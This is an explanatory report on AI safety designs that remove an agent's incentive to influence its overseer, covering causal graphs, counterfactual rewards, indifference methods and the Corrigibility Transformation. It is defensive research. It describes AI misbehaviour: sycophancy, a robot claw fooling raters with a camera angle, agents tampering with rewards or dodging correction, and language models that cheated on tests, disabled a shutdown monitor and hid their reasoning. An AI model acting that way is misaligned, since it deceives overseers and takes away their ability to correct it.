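# How designs that remove an AI agent's incentive to influence its overseer depend on correct causal models and counterfactuals

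## What it means to remove an incentive, and what has to be true for it to work

Many AI systems learn from judgments of their work. A person or another program scores an answer, and training makes whatever scored well more likely. The overseer is the person or process that judges, corrects or rewards the system. An agent (a system that chooses actions to pursue an objective) can raise its score by doing better work or by influencing the overseer's judgment, for example by flattering them, tiring them out or controlling what they see. An incentive-removal design is an objective or training method under which the agent gains nothing by influencing the overseer's judgment, though it is still able to do so.

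*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2017 case in which a robot claw was trained to grasp objects using human feedback. The human judges watched from a single camera angle, so their approval did not distinguish a real grasp from one that only looked real. The agent learned to place the claw between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding it.

A related problem in language models is sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception or illegality. Stanford's account of the study (2026) adds that participants rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI as objective at the same rate. The participants were ordinary users, not trained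 raters, but an overseer would also be unable to discount flattery they couldn't notice. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, about an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT too agreeable, lists a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down among the changes that may have contributed.

Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy such rewards cause. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier findings that some sycophantic behaviours strengthen after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but notes that nobody had fully traced the mechanism. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three datasets of human preferences. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at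 successive stages of training. On a test of factual questions, most of the increase in two open models, SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, came before any training on preferences. Preference training, the last stage, added 7.2 percentage points for Tülu 3 and nothing for SmolLM3.

The incentive seems to exist, but less consistently than usually described, and a model can learn to flatter without it. An incentive-removal design stops rewarding the habit of flattery, but whether it also reduces the habit depends on how an uninfluenced overseer would score flattery. The stronger reason to worry about the incentive is what it could lead to. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which a tired overseer approves any fluent rationale, and training on that approval reinforces the conditions that weakened the overseer's judgment. This loop is a hypothesis, but an agent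 that can predict what its overseer will fail to inspect has more to gain from it.

### An example with numbers

This example and its numbers are invented for this report. An agent can do solid work or flattering work. Solid work leaves the overseer sober, meaning in their usual critical frame of mind, and earns a score of 6. Flattering work charms the overseer and earns 10. The other two combinations never happen, but if they did, a sober overseer would give the flattering work 3, and a charmed one would give the solid work 8.

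| | Overseer sober | Overseer charmed |
|---|---|---|
| Solid work | 6 | 8 |
| Flattering work | 3 | 10 |

An agent that maximises its ordinary reward chooses flattering work, which scores 10, over solid work, which scores 6. The sober overseer would score the flattering work 3 points below the solid work (3 against 6), but charming the overseer adds 7 points (from 3 to 10), for a net gain of 4. An incentive-removal design removes those 7 points by scoring each piece of work as the sober overseer would have scored it. The agent then chooses solid work, which scores 6, over flattering work, which scores 3.

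### Forbidding influence, or making it worthless

A more familiar remedy is a rule against manipulation. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) quotes the best-known version, from a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues on corrigibility, the property of accepting outside correction. Under that rule, the agent "must not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers". Such a rule constrains the agent but doesn't change its rewards. In the example, flattery is still worth 4 points more than solid work, so the agent still gains from any form of flattery that the rule's wording doesn't cover or its enforcers don't detect. A more capable agent can find more of these forms.

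Removing the incentive requires designers to define less. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) developed the idea for "delicate state", meaning parts of the world that are hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately, such as a person's political beliefs. Designers need only ensure that the agent gains nothing from changes to those beliefs, without defining which beliefs the person ought to hold or where persuasion becomes manipulation.

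The design gives a weaker guarantee than the rule does. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent with no incentive to influence a variable differs from one that tries not to influence it and from one that tries to keep it constant. An agent with no such incentive may still influence the variable, which is called a side effect here. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob would have had no reason to start the fire if the insurance had paid out anyway, but he would still have started it if something else had been certain to destroy the car.

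For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues also require the delicate state to be stable, so that unmotivated influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right spots but not under random fumbling. A single natural behaviour with a bad outcome shows that a state is unstable, but they say that proving stability is an open challenge. Carey and Everitt find a different gap in "indifference" methods, which adjust an agent's utility so that it gains nothing by influencing a shutdown instruction. These methods remove that incentive but give the agent no reason to keep the human properly informed, and an uninformed human may issue the wrong instruction even if no one has manipulated them.

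### Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

The claim that an agent gains nothing by influencing its overseer is a causal claim, and checking it requires some causal vocabulary. A causal graph consists of variables joined by arrows that represent direct causal influence and never form a loop. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, borrow a standard example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm determines whether the security company calls. The arrows get their meaning from interventions, in which something outside the system sets a variable. For example, setting off the alarm by hand changes whether the company calls but not whether there is a burglar in the house.

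A graph records which variables influence which, but not how. A structural causal model supplies the rest. In the form that Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, take over from Pearl, it has four components:

- the variables that the model describes;
- a random input for each variable, standing for everything the model leaves out;
- a function for each variable, which computes its value from its parents in the graph and its random input;
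- a probability distribution over the random inputs.

Once the random inputs have values, the functions determine every other variable. An intervention on a variable X, written do(X = x), replaces X's function with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged.

A counterfactual describes what would have happened on a particular occasion. Computing it requires keeping the random inputs consistent with what actually happened, making the intervention, and rerunning the functions. The graph alone is not enough, because structural causal models with the same graph can give different answers.

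Incentive-removal designs need a slightly stranger kind of counterfactual, called a nested counterfactual. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online. Putting it online affects students' test results both directly and through attendance. A nested counterfactual is what the results would be if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online. No real classroom is ever in that state, but the model still gives a definite number for the results. The 3 in the payoff table is also a nested counterfactual, since it is the score for flattering work with the overseer in the state that solid work would have left them in.

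*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a causal influence diagram as a causal graph in which some variables are an agent's decisions, some are utilities, and the rest describe the environment. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it chooses. A decision has no function that determines its value until the agent adopts a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action based on what it knows. The running example needs three variables: the work (D, the decision), the overseer's state (O) and the score (U, the utility). Arrows run from D to O, from O to U, and directly from D to U, because the quality of the work also affects the score.

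### The instrumental control incentive and its graphical test

Everitt and colleagues define in *Agent Incentives* what it means for an agent to gain by influencing a variable as a means to its utility. There is an instrumental control incentive on X, in a situation where the agent has observed pa, if for every optimal policy π* some alternative decision d satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa].$$

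The right-hand side is the utility the agent expects. On the left, only X takes the value that d would have given it, and everything else follows from the decision the agent actually made. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues in the same research group, gives a plainer account using two copies of the decision. The first copy affects the world only through X, and the second affects it through everything else. The incentive is present if the first copy makes a difference to utility.

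In the example, the optimal policy under ordinary reward is flattery, with a utility of 10. If we change only the overseer's state, to what it would have been had the agent done solid work, utility drops to 3. Because utility changes, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's state.

The causal diagram is enough to show that this could happen, without any numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility that passes through X. Without such a path, either the decision cannot change X or X cannot change the utility, so giving X the value it would have had under a different decision doesn't change the utility. To show that a path makes the incentive possible, let every variable on the path after the decision copy the one before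 it, with values of 0 or 1. Utility then equals the decision, so the best decision is 1, and giving X the value it would have had under decision 0 lowers utility from 1 to 0.

If the path is absent from the causal diagram, the incentive is absent whatever the functions are. This is a strong guarantee, because it depends only on the diagram. If the path is present, the incentive exists for some choice of functions, but perhaps not for the real ones. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that the test cannot compare the strength of two incentives, ignores side effects, and requires somebody to know the causal relationships beforehand. The test also covers only one decision at a time, although the choice of a whole policy can count as one decision.

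The path test also helps a designer find which link to remove. The incentive requires a link from the action to the overseer and another from the overseer to the objective. Carey and colleagues give the example of a system that selects social media posts to maximise clicks. Posts shape users' opinions, and opinions shape clicks, so the system can gain by making users more predictable. Designers can do little about the effect of posts on opinions, but they can change the objective to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. The route through opinions is then a severed path, a causal route from action to utility that still exists in the world but that the design leaves out of the agent's objective. Objectives that count only the effects carried along chosen routes are called path-specific objectives.

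Carey and colleagues warn that the click predictor must not learn the effect it is meant to exclude, and they suggest training it on users who each saw only one post. They also warn that an incentive to control a proxy, meaning another variable that moves together with the user's opinion, can produce the same behaviour as an incentive to control the opinion.

Severing the path in the running example means deleting the arrow from O to U and computing the score as if the overseer were sober, whatever the agent does. The arrow from D to O stays, because flattery still charms the overseer. The optimal choice is now solid work, with a utility of 6. Changing the overseer's actual state doesn't change that utility, so the instrumental control incentive is gone.

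### The world, the designers' graph and the agent's world model

That conclusion holds for a diagram. Whether it also holds for a running system depends on three causal descriptions, and any two of them can conflict.

The real causal structure, which nobody sees in full, is distinct from the graph that the designers drew. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise separates the true structural causal model from a diagram of assumptions about it. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) observe in *Discovering Agents* that modellers often assume their causal model without much justification, and that mistakes in it carry over into the safety analysis. Both the real structure and the graph are distinct from the agent's world model, meaning whatever in the agent predicts the consequences of its actions, whether designers specified it or the agent learned it.

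Ward and colleagues note that the same formalism can represent either an agent's beliefs or objective reality, and they give an example where the difference matters. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is nervous, loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be his uncle. Louis's model treats the pedestrian and his uncle as two people, so he did not intend this killing, although he wanted his uncle dead. An analyst who had only the graph of objective reality, where they are one person, would get Louis's reasons wrong.

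The same kind of mismatch can defeat an incentive-removal design whether the error is in the designers' causal graph or in the agent's world model. Suppose the designers believe that the overseer's mood depends on the time of day and not on the agent's work. Their graph has no arrow from D to O, so the path test finds no incentive and they deploy ordinary reward. The agent then expects 10 for flattering work and 6 for the alternative, so it flatters. Or suppose the designers' graph is right and the design cuts the path, but the agent's world model predicts that a sober overseer would give flattering work 7 instead of 3. The agent compares 7 with 6 and flatters, even though the objective as written gives it no reward for charming the overseer.

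Greater capability should help with only one of these failures. *General agents contain world models* (2025) cites a proof by Richens and Everitt that any agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Such an agent should make fewer errors like the 7. This is not guaranteed, since the same paper shows that an agent can generalise across tasks without knowing how variables at the same moment affect one another. A better world model also does not correct the designers' graph, which may well omit routes to the overseer's judgment that a strong agent knows about.

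### Five conditions

Five conditions must hold for influence on the overseer to be worthless in practice and for the agent to behave accordingly. Each one applies only if the ones before it hold.

1. The designers' graph contains every route by which the agent's action reaches the overseer's judgment. The path test covers only the arrows in the diagram, and a route that nobody drew still pays.

2. The phrase "what the overseer would have judged without the agent's influence" has a definite meaning. Designers usually supply one by naming a default policy, a fixed behaviour that stands in for the absence of influence. A poor choice can undo the design while the path stays severed. If the default leaves the overseer charmed, the agent compares 10 for flattery with 8 for solid work. It has no incentive to charm anyone, and it charms the overseer as a side effect.

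3. The world model that computes this judgment is accurate about it. The difficulty is that the numbers it needs describe events that do not occur. Records of the running example would contain sixes and tens and not a single case of a sober overseer reading flattering work, so the model has to get the 3 from somewhere other than direct observation.

4. The design stays attached to the real overseer. It holds fixed some variable in the agent's world model that stands for the overseer's state. An ontology shift, a change in the concepts with which the world model describes the world, can leave that variable standing for something else, such as the contents of a rating form. The person's actual reaction is then back in the objective.

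5. Training produces the objective that the designers analysed. The designed objective is the one they wrote down; the trained objective is what the trained agent in fact pursues, as far as its behaviour reveals it. Kenton and colleagues argue that the thing that adapts to incentives is usually the training process, since a policy with frozen parameters generally does not respond when the consequences of its actions change. An incentive analysis therefore describes what training selects for. Several different trained objectives can pass that selection, and a model may also bring in habits of its own: the base models that *Don't Blame The Preferences* tested were already highly sycophantic on factual questions before anyone had rewarded them for pleasing a rater.

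## Choosing a design and writing down its assumptions

Every incentive-removal design scores an action using a substitute for the overseer's actual state. The action cannot change this substitute, which might be the overseer's state before the agent acted or the state they would have been in under a default policy. The designs differ mainly in what it takes to supply the substitute, and in whether the designer, a simulator or the agent must have the necessary knowledge.

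### A world where the agent can change its reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) compares several designs in one gridworld, a board on which the agent moves one square at a time. The board holds rocks, a diamond and a goal area, and the agent pushes objects by walking into them. One number sets the reward for each diamond in the goal area, and another sets the reward for each rock there. Each number is either +1 or −1. Together they form the implemented reward function, which determines the reward the agent actually receives.

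The overseer wants diamonds and no rocks, but the numbers start out wrong and reward rocks. If the agent steps on the overseer's square, the overseer corrects both numbers. If it steps on a square that holds a number, that number flips.

An agent that maximises the reward it receives sets both numbers to +1, then collects both rocks and diamonds. It gains through the causal path from its action to the later reward function to the later reward. In this example, Everitt and colleagues count both flipping the numbers and walking around the overseer to avoid correction as tampering.

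### Scoring the future with today's reward function

Under current-reward-function optimisation, the agent scores all its predicted future states with the reward function in force now. Write S_t for the state at time t, Θ_t for the reward function in force at that time, and k for the present step. The objective changes from

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\text{to}\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

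Flipping tomorrow's numbers no longer changes how the agent scores tomorrow when it plans today, but those numbers still determine what it will do tomorrow. An agent that is rewarded for rocks now and corrected later will spend the later steps removing the rocks it pushed in. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency, or TI, and the design takes two forms depending on whether the agent plans for it.

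A TI-considering agent predicts how its reward function will change and how it will then behave. In the gridworld, it does not change the numbers, but it avoids the overseer, so it keeps its faulty reward function and collects rocks. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present reward function would govern all its later actions, so it has no reason to protect that function. It passes the overseer, receives the correction and collects the diamond.

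The layout of the board helps the TI-ignoring agent because the overseer stands on its direct route. The agent has no incentive to seek or avoid correction, so if the overseer were in a far corner, the agent would go on collecting rocks.

Neither form needs a model of what the overseer wants. The TI-ignoring agent only has to predict ordinary states, such as where the rocks will end up. The TI-considering agent also has to predict future reward functions, and it works backwards from the last step to determine what it would do under each function. Everitt and colleagues recommend choosing between the two based on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting people change it. For a design meant to keep an overseer in charge, this advice favours the TI-ignoring form.

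A team can also end up with one of the forms without choosing it. Everitt and colleagues point to analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, an algorithm that learns the value of the actions the agent later takes, may be TI-considering. Q-learning, which learns the value of the best action available later, may be TI-ignoring.

### Learning the intended reward directly

In direct learning, the agent tries to maximise the reward the overseer intends, which it never observes. It treats what the overseer says or does as evidence about that intention. The agent cannot change the intention, so it gains nothing from altering a number on the board. In the gridworld, an agent that knows the overseer's correction is trustworthy goes to the overseer as soon as possible and then collects the diamond. It would ignore corrections from a source it knew to be unreliable.

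The design therefore depends on two distributions. The prior, P(Θ\*), gives the probability of each possible intention before any evidence arrives. The likelihood, P(D | Θ\*, S, A), gives the probability of each piece of feedback D, given an intention, the state and the agent's action. Nobody observes Θ\*, so the agent cannot learn the likelihood from its data and the designers have to specify it. One proposal assumes that the overseer is approximately rational, picking better options more often than worse ones. Everitt and colleagues object that feedback the agent has tampered with may not fit that assumption.

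If an agent's model leaves out the effect of charm on the overseer, the agent has no incentive to charm the overseer, but it can still form a false belief about what the overseer wants. In an invented example, the agent starts out 50% confident that the overseer wants the kind of work it is doing. Its likelihood assumes that the overseer approves wanted work 90% of the time and unwanted work 20% of the time, regardless of charm. A single approval then raises the agent's confidence to 82%. But if the overseer has been charmed and approves all work 95% of the time, wanted or not, the approval carries no information and the agent's confidence should have stayed at 50%.

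If the likelihood includes charm, the agent has a reason to keep the overseer sober, since sober feedback is more informative. Everitt and colleagues prove that, under assumptions described below, a direct learner's only reason to influence the overseer's data is to make it more informative. This incentive is usually welcome, but they note that an agent could act on it by forcefully interrogating the overseer.

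A programmer trying to build a direct learner can easily build a TI-ignoring agent by mistake. This happens when the code computes a best guess of the intended reward from the data so far and scores every simulated future with it. The code for a direct learner must instead work out, for each simulated future, what the agent would have learned along the way.

### Using the reward function that a safe policy would have produced

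A counterfactual reward function is the reward function that would have been in force if the agent had followed a fixed, safe default policy. In the gridworld, an agent following this policy walks to the overseer and stays there. The overseer would then have corrected the numbers, so the agent works for diamonds whatever the actual numbers are.

To evaluate a candidate policy, the agent goes through three steps:

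1. It predicts the states and reward functions that the candidate policy would lead to.
2. From these and its past observations, it infers what the overseer intends, and from that the reward functions that would have followed from the safe policy.
3. It scores the states from step 1 with the reward functions from step 2.

Everitt and colleagues see an advantage in this design over direct learning, because the agent can learn from experience how the overseer sets the reward. This requires the overseer's behaviour to follow stable causal mechanisms that are the same in the actual world and under the safe policy. The designers must still supply a prior over intended reward functions as well as the safe policy, since the published pseudo-code takes both as inputs.

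The design can also make an agent ignore a real correction. If the overseer objects to something that would never have come up under the safe policy, the counterfactual reward function doesn't include the objection, and the agent carries on. Everitt and colleagues propose making the agent TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process itself. If the counterfactual method causes problems, the overseer can then replace it with the current reward function, and the agent has no incentive to prevent this.

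### Three assumptions, and what happens when they fail

The results for these designs depend on three assumptions about the reward function, each of which corresponds to arrows missing from the causal diagram:

- It is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions.
- It is uninformative about state transitions: knowing it does not help to predict what the world will do next.
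- It is state-based: the reward for a moment depends on the state of the world at that moment, and not on which reward function is in force then.

| Agent | Assumptions needed | Incentive that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| TI-considering | All three | Preserve the current reward function |
| TI-ignoring | Private, state-based | None towards the reward function |
| Direct learning | All three, applied to the overseer's feedback | Make the feedback more informative about the intended reward |
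| Counterfactual reward function | All three | Make the actual reward function more informative about the counterfactual one |

The privacy assumption fails when anyone other than the agent reacts to the reward function. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. The assumption is hard to defend when the reward function is a person's judgment. An overseer who has been influenced may extend the agent's deadline or increase its budget, which helps the agent score well later even if every score is computed as though the overseer had not been influenced.

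If the reward function is informative, a TI-considering agent may tamper with it because the overseer's reaction could reveal something useful about the world. Human corrections often carry such information. For example, a doctor who tells a system not to prescribe penicillin to a patient is also reporting an allergy. The TI-ignoring agent avoids this problem if it plans as though its future selves would never look at later reward functions.

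The state-based assumption fails when the reward depends on the reward function itself. Suppose a team adds a bonus for every week in which the overseer makes no corrections. The agent then gains by avoiding correction, even though it evaluates every future with today's reward function, because that function gives uncorrected futures a higher score.

None of the results covers tampering with the reward function's input. The robot claw that exploited its camera angle didn't change its reward function, but gave it a misleading image. In another version of the gridworld, the agent can put pictures of diamonds over its camera lens. One proposed remedy computes the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the camera image, since the agent usually knows which diamonds are fake. This requires the reward function to interpret those beliefs correctly and the agent to observe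 enough of the world to form accurate ones.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues drop the privacy assumption. They divide the state of the world into a delicate part Z, such as the overseer's state of mind, and a robust part S, which is everything else. Each part can influence the other, and both can influence the reward.

To define a path-specific objective, the designers choose a default action ā, a policy π for the agent's later decisions, and a set G′ of arrows to keep. For a candidate action a, they set the action to a and recompute each other variable with the same random inputs as under ā. A variable receives its parent's recomputed value if the arrow between them is in G′, and otherwise the value the parent would have had under ā. The objective is the resulting utility minus the utility under ā.

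To remove the incentive over Z, the designers cut the arrows from the action to Z and also those from S to Z, from the present step onwards. The second cut matters because influence can be indirect. An agent could lengthen the overseer's queue of cases, which is part of S, and profit from the resulting fatigue. With both sets of arrows gone, nothing the agent does reaches Z within the objective, so Z keeps its default value Z_ā throughout. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, up to a constant,

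$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\varepsilon)=\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}(\varepsilon),$$

where ε stands for the random inputs. The objective is the ordinary utility of the action with the delicate variable held at its default value.

In the running example, Z is the overseer's state and the default action is solid work, which leaves the overseer sober. The path-specific effect is 6 − 6 = 0 for solid work and 3 − 6 = −3 for flattering work. Adding back the constant 6 gives the scores of 6 and 3 computed earlier. The objective also ignores any deadline extension that only a charmed overseer would have granted, because Z stays at its default value both where it affects S and where it affects the score.

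This protection requires a great deal of knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments cannot measure these effects beyond a single time step without further assumptions. The robust state after the agent's first action influences reward both along routes the design keeps and along routes through later values of Z, which the design cuts. Computing the objective therefore requires that state to take one value for the kept routes and another for the cut routes in a single run. A simulator can do this if it contains the functions and random inputs of a structural causal model.

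The estimate of Z's default value must also not depend on anything the agent's action affects. For example, if a team estimates the sober overseer's state from this week's ratings, and the agent's work has already shaped those ratings, the agent again has an incentive to influence the overseer.

Several other designs are special cases of this scheme. Current-reward-function optimisation holds the delicate variable at its present value, and the counterfactual reward function holds it at the value it would have under a default policy. Decoupled approval, which rewards a different action from the one the agent took, also fits.

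### The barging example

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the design with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and trying to take it achieves nothing while they are there. The agent can also push the person into the river, which earns no reward itself but clears the short path.

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path, for a reward of 10. Farquhar and colleagues measure the harm with an "oracle" score, which they assume the designers don't have. It subtracts 11 from the reward for barging, so the ordinary agent scores −1. The path-specific agent evaluates its plans with the person's position fixed at "on the path". This makes the short path worthless whether or not the agent barges first, so the agent takes the long path and gets 1 on both the reward and the oracle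 score. The loss of 9 points of reward is intended, because the reward left out something the designers cared about.

The agent does use the short path if the person is already in the river. When Farquhar and colleagues make the agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes barges by accident and then takes the short path. Its average reward rises to 1.43 and its oracle score falls to 0.9.

They regard this flexibility as often desirable, but it could be a problem when the agent has an overseer. An agent that accidentally charms its overseer, and then takes the charmed state as its new starting point, will flatter the overseer from then on. Whether it does so depends on the choice of default, which needs separate treatment.

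An impact measure penalises the agent for changing things, whereas a path-specific objective does not. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) contrasts the two using a content recommender. An impact measure rewards similarity between users' actual preferences and the preferences they would have had under safe content. A path-specific objective ignores users' actual preferences and computes the approval they would give if they had the hypothetical ones.

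Both designs need the same counterfactual. But an impact measure puts the actual preferences into the objective, so by the path test the agent can gain by controlling those preferences. For example, it could gain by preventing an overseer from changing their mind for good reasons.

### Compensating the agent for a change

Another way to make an event worthless to an agent is to let the event affect its reward and then cancel the gain. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates this with a robot that gives wristbands to people old enough to drink at the door of a concert and later serves drinks at the bar. Half the attendees are adults, and the robot can tell who is an adult by appearance two times in three. It loses a point if it asks for identification. If it doesn't ask, a human checks 1% of attendees after the robot's decision, corrects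 any mistake and deducts a point for it. At the bar, the robot earns a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without.

The robot earns about 0.50 points per attendee if it gives wristbands only to people who look adult, and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone, because each wristband means another paid drink.

The remedy is a compensating reward, paid once when the robot moves from the door to the bar. Let R be the reward for the door job, R′ the reward for the bar job, and h the history so far. The payment is

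$$C = V^*(R,h) - V(R',h),$$

where V\*(R, h) is the best total the robot could expect under R, and V(R′, h) is what it expects under R′ from its own policy. The robot's total is R′ + C. Viewed from the door, the expected bar reward cancels against the second term of C, and only the door reward remains. Judging by appearance then costs 1/300 of a point per attendee in expected fines, and giving everyone a wristband costs 1/200, so the robot judges by appearance. Once it reaches the bar, the payment is in the past, and it maximises R′. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that this works in general: the agent behaves optimally for the old reward before the change and for the new one after it.

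The cancellation has to be very accurate. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true world model, and they warn that if its own estimate differs, the calculation must use the agent's estimate. With their numbers, giving a wristband to someone who looks underage adds only 1/300 of a point in expected fines. If the payment undervalues each wristband, the robot keeps the difference. Once that difference exceeds about 0.0034, a third of one percent of the reward for a drink, the robot goes back to giving everyone a wristband.

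The payment is also fragile, because an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose expected reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest cancelling slightly less than the full bar reward to make the payment more stable, but in this example the shortfall has to be less than that third of one percent.

Their other methods depend on how the designers define the event. Formally, an event is a function that takes the complete history of observations and actions and returns the probability that the event happened. It is unriggable if its expected value, given any history so far, is the same under every policy. "The attendee has a wristband" is riggable, but "the attendee would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identification" is unriggable because it depends only on the attendee's age. A robot rewarded according to the second event gives wristbands and drinks to the people it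 believes are adults.

Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that if the reward depends on a hypothetical event, people can no longer steer the agent by changing the real one. To allow such steering, they propose rewarding the robot for drinks only in the cases that the human checked. It earns a point for serving a checked adult and loses one for serving a checked minor. The robot cannot influence who gets checked or how old they are, so it does best by serving only those it believes to be adults. For an overseer, this resembles rewarding the agent only on randomly audited cases, provided that the agent cannot influence the selection or the auditor's finding.

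### The Corrigibility Transformation

An agent may also want to influence its overseer in order to avoid correction. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from almost any goal and builds a version of it that accepts updates, including being shut down. The construction has four parts:

1. Each action includes a choice to accept or reject any update that arrives through a designated channel, and rejecting costs nothing.
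2. The reward for an action is its predicted long-run value under the original goal if the agent rejected updates, even when it accepts them.
3. Accepting earns a small bonus, δ.
4. The agent cares only about its immediate reward, which it receives after choosing the action and before carrying it out.

In symbols, with a₀ for an action that rejects updates and a₁ for the same action accepting them,

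$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q_G(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot\mathbb{1}[i=1].$$

The design relies on a counterfactual prediction, Q_G(s, a₀), which is the reward the agent would collect under its original goal G if it took action a₀ in state s, refused any update and pursued G from then on. The transformed agent neither refuses updates nor pursues G after the action.

In Hudson's first experiment, an agent earns 32 for reaching a target, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step. On the way it crosses a tile that sends a shutdown signal 90% of the time, unless it first presses a button that disables the tile. The agent gets a bonus of 8 for accepting shutdown. Suppose the direct route takes 6 steps and the route via the button takes 10.

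| | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, reject shutdown | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 2.4 | 31.5 |
| Press button, reject shutdown | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Press button, accept shutdown | 19.2 | 27.2 |

If the agent could not reject shutdown, pressing the button would score higher under the original goal, at 19.2 against 2.4. Because the agent can freely reject shutdown, the detour to the button wastes time, and accepting shutdown then scores higher under the new reward. The agent also has no reason to linger and collect the bonus repeatedly, because it cares only about immediate reward.

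The agent itself makes the prediction, through a second output of the neural network that chooses its actions. MONA instead relies on a human's prediction of an action's value. To learn the prediction, the agent needs experience of what happens when it rejects updates, so Hudson has the "accept" action take effect only some of the time during training. Episodes without any update also help, because accepting and rejecting then lead to the same outcomes.

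Two of Hudson's conditions closely resemble the assumptions about reward functions. The original goal must not place value on which goal the agent has, which is the state-based assumption. The guarantee that the agent performs as well as before also requires the world to respond only to the agent's actions and not to the goal behind them, which is a form of privacy. A further condition, specific to this design, is that every other way of blocking an update must leave the agent at least slightly worse off, because otherwise it has no reason to prefer the official channel.

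In the first gridworld, the transformed agent accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs in the two layouts where the designated tile was active. That is close to the maximum, since the signal came only 90% of the time, and no other training method reached 10%. The methods differed less clearly in the second gridworld. The transformed agent accepted 98% of updates, and agents that received a large reward for being updated accepted 96%. However, the rewarded agents sometimes passed up ripe fruit to trigger an update.

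Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The prompt warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When told to pass the tests and given the option of disabling the monitor, the models disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. This is evidence that the models can follow the transformed goal when a prompt describes it, but it isn't evidence that training would give them that goal.

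The models continued to cheat in 92% of cases. The transformation removes the incentive to escape correction but does not change the original goal. If that goal is to win the overseer's ordinary approval, the agent still gets more approval from flattery than from solid work. A designer who also wants to remove the incentive to flatter has to apply one of the other designs to the original goal first.

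### What to write down for each design

The record of each assumption needs to include who is responsible for it as well as the assumption itself, because greater capability tends to improve the agent's own predictions but not the likelihood or causal graph that the designers wrote.

| Design | Path it cuts | Knowledge required | Who must have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current reward function, TI-ignoring | From the action through later reward functions to reward, including the route through the agent's own later behaviour | The reward function now in force; how actions change ordinary states | Agent |
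| Current reward function, TI-considering | From the action through later reward functions to reward, but not the route through later behaviour | The same, plus how the reward function will change | Agent |
| Direct learning | None to cut, because the action cannot change the intended reward | A prior over intentions; how the overseer's feedback depends on them, including when the agent has influenced it | Designer |
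| Counterfactual reward function | From the action through the actual reward function to reward | A safe policy and a prior; how the overseer would have set the reward under that policy | Designer for the policy and prior; agent for the prediction |
| Path-specific objective | From the action to the overseer's state, both directly and through other variables | The causal graph and a default; the overseer's state under the default; the functions and random inputs over several steps | Designer for the graph and default; simulator for the rest |
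| Compensating reward | From the action through an event to the reward that follows it | When the change happens; the expected totals under the old and new rewards, as the agent estimates them | Designer for the change; agent's world model for the totals |
| Reward tied to an unriggable event | From the action to the event that sets the reward | A definition of the event that no policy can influence; its probability given the history | Designer for the definition; agent's world model for the probability |
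| Corrigibility Transformation | From the action through updates to the agent's later pursuit of its goal | Which channels count as designated; the value of each action under the original goal if the agent rejected updates | Designer for the channels; agent for the prediction |

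## Checking the causal graph, and how much error a stronger agent can exploit

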